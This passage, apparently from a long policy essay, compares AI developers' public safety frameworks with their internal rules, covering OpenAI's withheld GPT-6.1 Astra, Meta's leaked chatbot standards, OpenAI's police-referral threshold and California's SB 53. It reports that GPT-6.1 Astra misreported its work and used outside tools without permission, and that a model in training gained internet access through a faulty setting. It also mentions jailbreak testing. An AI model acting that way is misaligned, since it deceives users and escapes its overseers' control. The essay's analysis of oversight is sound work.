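| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the research threshold again; required Anthropic to disclose redactions; limited who on its staff must see full risk reports |

Two of these changes, giving the Trust more power and disclosing redactions, help outsiders, but the change to staff access lets some employees see less. Anthropic previously had to share fully unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the other cleared staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explains that some information is both material to its risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company.

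Older revisions show why a company might want to avoid precise rules. The first version specified that testers should use 1% of a model's training compute to bring out its abilities, and that there should be a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic replaced these figures with general requirements in October 2024 because it had found that specific methods go out of date. It also changed how often it had to run full assessments, from every three months to every six months of improvements or every fourfold increase in effective compute, because the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well. Both explanations are plausible, but the new text makes it harder than the 2023 text did for a reader to catch the company missing a deadline or using too small a buffer.

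### Scoring the documents

Stelling and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to measure what the frameworks promise. They scored twelve companies on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they gave quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for a version of its policy that it has since replaced, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median company could triple its score, to 54%, by adopting all the best practices found among its peers.

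The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score there was 20%, while the best practices combined would have scored 75%. Most companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. The immaturity of AI science doesn't easily explain this, because banks and airlines worked out such arrangements long ago. In risk analysis, the best practices combined reached only 39%, and it seems more likely there that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

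All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they are willing to accept. Collman and his co-authors, who looked at five earlier frameworks, regard the lack of such a definition as the central failure. They argue that a company should estimate the total risk that remains after its safeguards, including risks it hasn't thought of, and stop if that risk exceeds the benefits. None of the five frameworks set out a process for estimating probabilities.

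The two critiques therefore differ on how much companies could improve by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues see considerable room for improvement in existing practices. If Collman and his co-authors are right, a company could copy all of its competitors' best ideas and still lack the most important part. Collman and his co-authors argue that a company should publish its estimates of very rare catastrophes even if they are little better than guesses, and update them as it learns more, as mature industries do.

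The scores don't measure how the companies behave. Stelling and colleagues mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was a good one, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. A company could quickly raise its score by adding a paragraph about internal audit, but it would gain nothing for holding back a dangerous model for months under an unpublished rule. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Reading OpenAI's framework can't establish whether that allegation is true.

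### Which standard did GPT-6.1 Astra fail?

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it can be to connect a company's actions to its published rules. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was more deceptive, and didn't always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also tended to go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

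In a post on 18 November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when more time is needed to meet "our safety standards". Several published texts might contain those standards.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had published the threshold in advance, so readers could compare the finding with it and follow most of the company's reasoning. They could see that meeting the threshold required stronger safeguards, including during development, but they couldn't tell how strong those safeguards had to be.

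This is much harder to do for GPT-6.1 Astra. The thresholds in OpenAI's framework concern what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and a model doesn't become more capable by misreporting its work. The framework also deals with misalignment, so OpenAI might have reasoned that a more deceptive model with strong hacking skills needs better safeguards. But the framework sets no level of assurance, so a reader couldn't have worked out from it that this model would fail.

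In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, models used internally, where there is a risk that they will circumvent oversight. The internal coverage comes closer to addressing a model that oversteps its permissions. However, OpenAI describes the document as an application of relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which it says includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". The *Frontier Governance Framework* is therefore unlikely to contain a stricter standard for release than the Preparedness Framework does.

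A model that misleads users about its work presumably also falls short of OpenAI's Model Spec, but all models fall short sometimes. Jain's comparison implies that GPT-6 Astra was also deceptive to some degree, and OpenAI released it. To explain why one model passed and the other didn't, a reader would need to know how much deception OpenAI allows in a model it releases.

The company's explanations suggest at least three different standards. Jain's account fits a rule that a new model must not be worse than the last one. The phrase "our safety standards" sounds more like a fixed threshold. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision as "normal course" on CNBC because the model would not have been good for users, which sounds like an ordinary judgement about whether a product is ready.

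These standards could produce different decisions about the next model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-6 Astra misreports its work in 2% of tasks, GPT-6.1 Astra in 5%, and a new model in 3%. A rule against doing worse than GPT-6 Astra would require OpenAI to hold the new model back, while a fixed limit of 4% would allow its release. If the decision is a product judgement, OpenAI could release the model or hold it back, and a large improvement in coding might outweigh the extra deception.

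OpenAI's decision was cautious, and it doesn't seem to have broken any published promise. The unpublished standard may well have been stricter than the published ones, which would be much better than a looser one. But if OpenAI later relaxes the standard under pressure from a competitor, outsiders will have no earlier text to compare with the new decision.

### What OpenAI added in November

The 18 November post gives more information about OpenAI's procedures than the company's frameworks do. A few of its rules are quite precise. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it monitors all internal deployments where a model uses tools. An investigator with access to the company could clearly establish whether it follows either rule.

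The post also shows that OpenAI is prepared to stop work when something goes wrong. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post. The halt did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order.

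The rule for moving a model from one stage to the next is far less precise. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether its combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". It makes sense to require more protection for a model that can do more and reach more, but "sufficient" is as imprecise here as "sufficiently minimize" is in the Preparedness Framework.

Safety cases might eventually fill some of that gap, because they require a company to write down its argument and the evidence for it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offered initial guidelines that OpenAI expected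 to change. By November OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Both statements can be true, since a company can start using a process before it meets its own ideal, but they leave it unclear how complete a safety case has to be before training can continue. The September guidelines also cover training, whereas OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra at the point of release.

OpenAI's main framework has fallen behind its practice. In August, the company said that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates to 2023, as Free Press Journal reported. It paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That autumn, OpenAI's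 rules were spread across the framework it was replacing, a second framework written for regulators and a series of blog posts.

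## What do internal policies decide that published ones leave out?

Outsiders rarely get to compare a company's internal rules with its public ones. A leak made this possible at Meta, and a mass shooting in Canada made it partly possible at OpenAI by forcing the company to explain when it calls the police. Some developers also now publish much of the text of the behaviour specifications they train their models on, which allows another comparison. The Meta and OpenAI cases concern what a chatbot may say to a child and what a company does when a user's conversations frighten its staff, rather than capability thresholds.

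### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to the Reuters story, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document was more than 200 pages long and defined what chatbot behavior staff and contractors should accept when building and training Meta's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards, according to the document.

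The passage that caused the most anger allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Another allowed them to praise a child's attractiveness and included an example involving an eight-year-old. The standards forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but the sentence Reuters quoted did not cover children aged 13 to 17.

Much of the rest dealt with ordinary problems of content moderation, in similar detail.

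| Subject | What the standards ruled out | What they allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Hate speech in general | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people |
| False claims | False content with no warning that it is untrue | An invented story about a British royal's sexual health, with a disclaimer |
| Violent images | Death and gore; one small girl impaling another | A boy punching a girl; adults, even elderly ones, being punched or kicked |
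| Sexualised images of celebrities | Nude pictures of Taylor Swift | A picture of her holding an enormous fish, as a way to deflect the request |

A contractor can't tell from a ban on hate speech how to handle a request for an essay on race and intelligence. The example in Meta's internal policy allows the essay, though few people would agree with that answer. Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled by Meta's decision and pointed out that letting a user post such material is different from producing it.

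Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit content that sexualises children. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. In a statement carried by Fox News, the company also distinguished its policies from the "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" in which its teams worked through hypothetical situations.

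The distinction between policies and examples matters less than Meta suggests, although a bad example could slip into a document of that length. Contractors typically use such a document to mark which of a chatbot's answers are acceptable, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like those. If the policy forbids sexualising children but the example beside it accepts flirting with a teenager, a contractor has good reason to follow the example, which then shapes how the model is trained. Fuller had a similar worry about unpublished instructions that change what a published law means. The extracts don't show how often Meta's chatbots behaved this way, or how many of their answers came from training on these examples.

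Meta removed the passages about children only after Reuters asked about them. Stone said the company hadn't revised other passages that Reuters had flagged. Meta declined to release the new version, so the public didn't know what rule had replaced the one it removed.

In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, US Senator Hawley (2025) demanded every version of the standards and asked who had approved the policies, how long they had applied and whether Meta had misled the public. Senator Markey (2025) asked how Meta adds examples to the document and who approves them. He also observed that the standards repeatedly used children in examples, although Meta supposedly bars them from its platforms.

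Later that August, another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, admitted that earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new measures "interim changes", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025). That is somewhat inconsistent with Stone's account that the policies were sound and only the examples were wrong.

Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reported that the revised rules for contractors became public through a second leak, to Business Insider. They bar content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025) reported that they also prohibit romantic roleplay and advice about intimacy if the user is a minor, and romantic roleplay if any user asks the chatbot to play a minor.

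The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) understood why Meta kept the original confidential but found it frustrating, because documents like it are some of the best descriptions of how these systems should behave. Meta may have had good reason to keep some of the 200 pages secret, for instance if they would have helped people get around the image filters. It is much harder to justify hiding the rule on romantic conversations with children. Parents could have used it to decide whether to let their children talk to the chatbot, and publishing it would not have helped anyone misuse the system. If Meta had published that rule, it would probably have had to withdraw it within days.

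### When does OpenAI call the police?

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, forbid using its services for threats, violence or weapons. Users who break the rules may lose access, and they can appeal. The policies also state that OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house. They contain no similar statement about reporting planned violence to the police.

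The second document is a policy on government requests for user data. Under it, OpenAI (2026) generally requires a warrant or its equivalent before giving US authorities the content of conversations, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. The policy details what an officer must include in an emergency request, but it gives no criteria for cases where OpenAI contacts the police first.

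OpenAI sometimes contacts law enforcement on its own initiative. It disclosed this in August 2025, in the middle of a long blog post about mental health. Al-Sibai described users' angry reaction in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*.

OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI decided to ban the account and tell nobody. The account's owner, an 18-year-old, later killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to Origo's *Kanada pert indított az OpenAI ellen a tragikus iskolai lövöldözés után* (2026), a Hungarian news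 report.

On 26 February, after a meeting with Canadian ministers, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. She said that in June 2025 the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". She added that OpenAI had revised its criteria "several months ago" with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, and that under the new protocol it would refer the same account to the police.

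O'Leary writes in her letter that the new criteria are "more flexible", because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack even when there is a risk of imminent violence. This suggests that the old criteria gave those details a lot of weight. She also says the test has changed from imminent "planning" to imminent "risk", which is broader. If a user spent a week describing a school shooting without naming a school, a gun or a date, the old criteria would probably not have led to a referral, but the new ones might.

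Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly when the new criteria took effect. Global News asked the company repeatedly and got no answer, according to its article *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The date matters because, by OpenAI's account, it had criteria that would have caught this user months before the attack. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention checking accounts that the company had banned under the old criteria.

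The letter revealed a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it did not find this account until after the police had named the attacker. O'Leary promised to improve that system, set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and periodically review the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes the process more fully. Automated systems flag an account, and trained reviewers read the conversation in context. Some cases go to a deeper investigation that assesses the risk with "structured criteria". If there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. The post gives the order of the steps and the general standard but not the structured criteria, so a reader can't work out what would happen to the user in the example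 above.

Flexible criteria may well be safer than a checklist, since a dangerous person can easily leave out the date. But they make the rule less definite, even for the people who apply it. OpenAI's Brian Fishman told the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024, that legal experts make the judgement calls, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*.

### What OpenAI admits and what others allege

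Families of victims and injured survivors filed seven lawsuits in April 2026. Thirty more followed on 2 September, and the Province of British Columbia and a school board sued together on 21 September. By then 38 Tumbler Ridge cases were before the federal court in northern California, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). The table's account of the lawsuits' claims comes mainly from The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

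| Question | What OpenAI says | What the lawsuits allege |
|---|---|---|
| What did its system find? | A violation of the usage policy | "Gun violence activity and attack planning" |
| What did staff recommend? | Nothing public on this; the case did not meet the threshold | An internal safety team recommended telling the police, and leaders vetoed it |
| Who made the decision? | Not Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs | The decision was in Lehane's hands |
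| Why did nobody call the police? | Reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning | The company put its reputation ahead of people's safety |

Mint, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources, says OpenAI employees read the user's messages as a sign of possible real violence and wanted to alert the police. Sam Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. But *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a Korean legal column (정 and 정, 2026), stresses that an apology doesn't admit legal liability. Nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were, who made the decision or whether a report would have prevented the attack.

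The columnists also point out that the threshold for a referral is OpenAI's own rule, and that a case can fall below it even though the law required a warning. OpenAI's statements don't make this distinction clear. A court would have to decide whether the threshold itself was good enough.

The legal basis for such a duty is uncertain. Sharma reports that British Columbia's complaint starts from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist whose patient told him he intended to kill a woman and then did. Therapists in California can have a duty to protect people their patients threaten, but no court has extended that duty to an AI company. OpenAI hasn't yet answered the substance of the claims. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company has asked the court to dismiss the families' cases, arguing that they belong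 in British Columbia.

The lawsuits could still make the internal rule public. The plaintiffs in the September cases want all of OpenAI's internal documents on the decision not to tell the police, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). British Columbia wants the attacker's conversations, which OpenAI has given to the Canadian police but not published. Without those conversations, even someone who had the old criteria couldn't tell whether OpenAI had applied them correctly.

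The province alleges, among other things, that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly. If courts accept that argument, companies could become more secretive, because their lawyers may advise them to promise as little as possible in public. The Korean columnists see a similar problem with monitoring, because a company that looks for dangerous users may bear more responsibility than one that never looks. They conclude that a company should settle in advance who decides on referrals and by what criteria, and keep a record that nobody can alter.

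### From 15 referrals a year to 200 in a quarter

According to Mint, OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases to the police each year. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before.

OpenAI probably applies a different rule now, given how large the change is, but the figures don't prove it. The first comes from unnamed sources and the second from the company, and they may not count the same things. ChatGPT may also have more users now, the automated systems may find more of the dangerous users, or OpenAI may have hired more reviewers.

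Readers also can't tell from the figures how accurate the referrals are. In an invented example, a strict rule used to produce five referrals a quarter, one of them about a person who would have attacked someone. If OpenAI keeps the rule and searches 40 times as many similar accounts, it will make 200 referrals, 40 of them concerning real attackers. If it searches the same accounts with a looser rule, it might also make 200 referrals, but with only four concerning real attackers, and the police would visit 196 people who would have hurt nobody. The company could truthfully publish the same total in both cases.

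Readers can't tell these cases apart without knowing how many accounts the reviewers examined and how many referrals the police found credible. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 that might help. It will cover the second half of 2026, and later reports will follow every six months with data and anonymised examples, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*. The examples could be more useful than the totals, because readers would learn more about the threshold from a few borderline cases, with the decision and the reason for each, than from the phrase "imminent and credible".

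### Privacy and the threshold

There is a serious case for calling the police rarely. Many people who type violent things into a chatbot are writing fiction, venting anger or describing thoughts that frighten them. If they expect a report, some will stop talking about those thoughts, and the chatbot won't be able to direct them to help. A police visit can also do harm by itself. According to Mint, OpenAI pointed to the distress that unannounced police visits cause young people and their families, and its legal team argued for giving users more privacy. A visit from armed police also can't be undone, unlike an account ban, which can be reversed on appeal.

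A company can also be liable under privacy law for reporting too much. The Korean columnists explain that a South Korean provider that voluntarily gives investigators a user's conversations may have to justify the disclosure under the exception for urgent threats to life or safety. If the provider stays silent, it risks a negligence claim.

Another argument for a high threshold is that police can't follow up every report. YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry that it would be impractical to report all the hate speech the company removes, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. OpenAI doesn't seem to have this problem yet, since 200 referrals in three months, presumably spread over several countries, is not many.

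The *Journal*'s account of a meeting in the summer of 2025 shows how hard individual cases are to decide. Staff discussed about ten cases to settle the criteria, and investigators pushed for far more referrals. OpenAI had told the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a shooting, but it didn't report a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a photograph of himself with a gun and a map of his school. As far as the employees know, the Texas teenager has not hurt anyone.

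Perhaps OpenAI's leaders saw one case as planning and the other as fantasy. That distinction is defensible, and a privacy advocate might support it. But the Texas teenager had supplied a target and a means, so a parent at his school might reasonably object. Neither the advocate nor the parent could have read OpenAI's criteria.

These arguments favour a high threshold, but not keeping it entirely secret. Users who care about privacy have as much reason to want to know the rule as parents do, because it determines when a company will show their conversations to the police. The threshold needs some protection from people who would use it to avoid detection, but OpenAI can withhold the exact signals its systems look for and still publish its general criteria, the job title of the person who decides, and the date of each change. Its statement that users can meet the threshold without mentioning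 a target, means and timing probably doesn't help attackers much, since it warns them that leaving out such details may not protect them.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, told reporters that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" and called for a minimum standard across Canada. A statute would at least be public and apply equally to OpenAI's competitors. But someone would still have to judge whether a particular teenager poses an imminent risk, and the company's staff would presumably make that judgement first, using their own internal guidance.

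### Exceptions to the usage policies

OpenAI's usage policies also allow it to grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions" to certain restrictions if the use benefits society and has suitable safeguards. National security and law enforcement uses, for example, need the company's approval. When OpenAI reviews a request, it considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and what the partner has promised. The policies don't list which partners have exceptions or which restrictions OpenAI has lifted for them.

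This is more open than the executive at the invented company, who quietly signed an exception to the testing rule. The policies also have a changelog going back to 2021 and a link to the previous version, so readers can follow changes to the text more easily than with some safety frameworks. But the number of exceptions can grow without any change to the text.

Users can't safely find the limits by experiment either. The policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get around safeguards, so someone who sends alarming messages to see what happens may lose their account.

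### Do developers train their models on the published text?

Meta's contractor guidelines shaped its chatbots but were never meant for the public. OpenAI's Model Spec and what Anthropic calls a constitution for its model Claude serve a similar purpose at a more general level, and both are published.

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI says it trains its models to follow the principles in the document, but acknowledges that the public text may leave out some details and that models in use don't yet fully reflect it. OpenAI also says the public text is fully consistent with how it intends its models to behave. If true, this rules out the situation Meta described, where internal examples contradicted the policy. An unpublished note may add detail to the Model Spec, but if it permits something the Model Spec forbids, OpenAI's claim is false. Someone would need to see the unpublished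 notes to check this.

Anthropic trained Claude on a long document about its character and values for some time before publishing it. The company's public constitution had been a fairly short list of principles from 2023. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of the longer document. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed that the output was based on a real document used in training. Anthropic published a full constitution in January 2026. It had already intended to release the text, but until the model reproduced it, outsiders had a much less complete account of what Claude was supposed to be like.

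According to Claude's new constitution, Anthropic trains Claude to understand the document and uses it to produce and grade other training material. The constitution covers only the company's main, generally available models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines on matters such as ambiguous cybersecurity requests or known tricks for getting around its safeguards. If these guidelines conflict with the constitution, the constitution takes priority.

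Internal guidelines probably decide many of the difficult cases. Whether Claude helps a stranger who wants to test a company's network for weaknesses may depend more on cybersecurity guidance than on a general statement about being helpful and avoiding harm. There is good reason to keep a list of known tricks private, but less reason to do so for a guideline on the limits of Claude's medical advice, since millions of people may rely on the answers.

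OpenAI has shown that a company can publish rules at this level of detail. Its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) released safety policies for teenagers, written as prompts for a content-classification model that other developers can use. ChatGPT itself may not use the same wording. *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) reports that OpenAI had already updated its Model Spec for users under 18 in December 2025.

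In October 2026, OpenAI announced new rules on violence, some precise and some vague. ChatGPT will not reconstruct a past mass attack, including which weapons the attacker used and how they got them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Anyone can test whether it follows this rule. It may also end a conversation that shows signs of a fixation on violence, and OpenAI may pause the user's account if this happens several times. Constantin's description of the rules doesn't define "fixation" or give a number for "several". OpenAI has some reason to withhold the number, because it is a detection setting.

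Developers also steer a model with a system prompt, instructions that it receives before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own Claude apps, but other companies that build products on Claude write their own and can keep them private. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in 2025, its published prompts left out the instructions for tools such as web search.

xAI began to publish the prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025. Somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation, and Grok had started to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. One edit had changed how the chatbot answered the public, with no retraining. A developer can also change a prompt again within minutes, so a published copy is useful only if the company updates it just as quickly.

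Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with the published text, but the results are hard to interpret. OpenAI's April post says it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions that could meaningfully enable violence. According to HeadTopics, a report by the think tank Tech Against Terrorism found that ChatGPT refused only 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80% for other models. The low rate suggests a failure of congruence but doesn't establish one, because OpenAI also allows neutral questions about violence as long as the answer omits operational detail, and some of ChatGPT's answers may have met that condition. Even when an answer includes dangerous detail, the user can't tell from it whether the training failed or the model learned from unpublished guidance that draws the line somewhere else.

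## What must the law make public, and what may companies withhold?

SB 53, California's disclosure law, wouldn't have made public either Meta's rules on romantic chats with children or OpenAI's criteria for calling the police. The law is about catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also come about in one of three ways:

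- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A shooting deadlier than the one in Tumbler Ridge could still fall below the first threshold. The law mostly does not cover companies' rules about ordinary violence, self-harm and children, and companies can keep those rules private.

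### Who has to publish, and what

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning any person or company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

When a frontier developer of any size releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. Only large developers have to publish a framework. The penalty clause also covers only large developers, so a smaller one that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

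The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to the revenue test in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They pointed out that small companies can also build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The criticism is fair, and the governor's expert group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Legislators had nevertheless raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

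A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and how the developer reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. But the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. An earlier version of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required a protocol that described testing procedures "in specific detail". Under the final text, the invented company's promise of "adequate safeguards" would probably be enough.

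The rules for transparency reports are just as loose, and a company can meet them with a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives much more than a bare summary. Testers hired by OpenAI spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get around a safeguard for a whole set of harmful requests, and found six that fully worked. The British government's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI might have complied with SB 53 by writing only that testers had found weaknesses and that it would fix them. The law encourages companies to disclose more but doesn't require it.

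Even this detailed card leaves out part of what the company's decision-makers saw. OpenAI describes the card's section on cybersecurity safeguards as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which included more detail, some of which could help attackers. The Safety Advisory Group drew on the internal report when it found that the safeguards were good enough.

### Redacting a rule or leaving it out

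A developer may redact documents it publishes under SB 53 if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 allows redactions only on the grounds it lists, whereas the list in Anthropic's policy on its risk reports is open-ended. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to weigh their trade secrets against the public interest, which the Seoul signatories promised to do. It also doesn't require anyone to review redactions. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such clause, so the unredacted copy that a developer keeps for five years will probably matter only if the state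 investigates.

The business groups thought even this went too far. They argued that exempting sensitive information from disclosure would be better than making developers justify each redaction. That would be worse for readers, who couldn't tell whether a framework was vague or the developer had removed its most important passages.

A company can keep a rule private more easily by leaving it out of the framework than by redacting it. Suppose a company writes in its framework that a filter must stop 95% of dangerous requests, then blacks out the number. It must tell readers that it removed something and explain why. If it instead promises "adequate" safeguards and puts the 95% figure in an internal note, it has redacted nothing, so it owes no explanation and SB 53's five-year rule doesn't apply to the note.

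SB 53 seems to require a company to publish only a general description of its approach, although on a strict reading the law's definition of a framework, "documented technical and organizational protocols", could include the note. The law therefore protects readers fairly well against visible gaps in a document, but hardly at all against rules that were never in it.

### How assessments of internal use became confidential

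Under SB 53, a model counts as deployed only when its developer makes it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A company can therefore use a new model internally for months without publishing the transparency report required at deployment. Its framework must describe how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, but this description doesn't show readers what the company found when it assessed a particular model.

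An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. The Assembly committee lists the removal of this provision among the amendments legislators made in response to opposition. Large developers now send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the office in writing.

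The office may show the summaries only to staff with a specific need to know, and nobody can obtain them under the California Public Records Act. Its annual report, due from 2027, has to cover critical safety incidents but not the summaries. A separate clause lets the office forward incident reports to the Legislature and the governor, but doesn't mention the summaries.

The California Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that such assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The business groups wanted more protection, calling reporting every three months unnecessary. They also worried that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain what the office collects.

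Some of this information needs protection. A description of how an unreleased model evaded monitoring could help someone make another model do the same, and frequent reports might reveal a company's product plans. But these risks only justify removing passages, and SB 53 already has a procedure for that. Legislators could have required companies to publish a redacted summary and send a fuller one to the state.

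The Assembly committee noted that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, and that transparency reports cover only released models. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased. If a company describes such a danger only in its quarterly summary, the people at risk will not know about it, because the summary goes only to a few state employees.

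### Europe and New York

The EU gives its regulator much more information than California does, but guarantees the public less. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires a developer that signs its safety and security chapter to give the AI Office its full framework and a detailed report on each model the chapter covers. The developer must publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or mitigate the risks, and the summaries can leave out anything that would weaken the developer's safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

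An AI Office official can read the details and ask a company what it means by "adequate", but a member of the public can't. Europeans also benefit from California's SB 53, because anyone can read the frameworks that companies publish on their websites. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

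New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher than California's SB 53. The Assembly committee compared SB 53 with the version New York's legislature passed in 2025, which allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for repeat violations. Legislators then agreed to amendments that brought the act much closer to SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office gave the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

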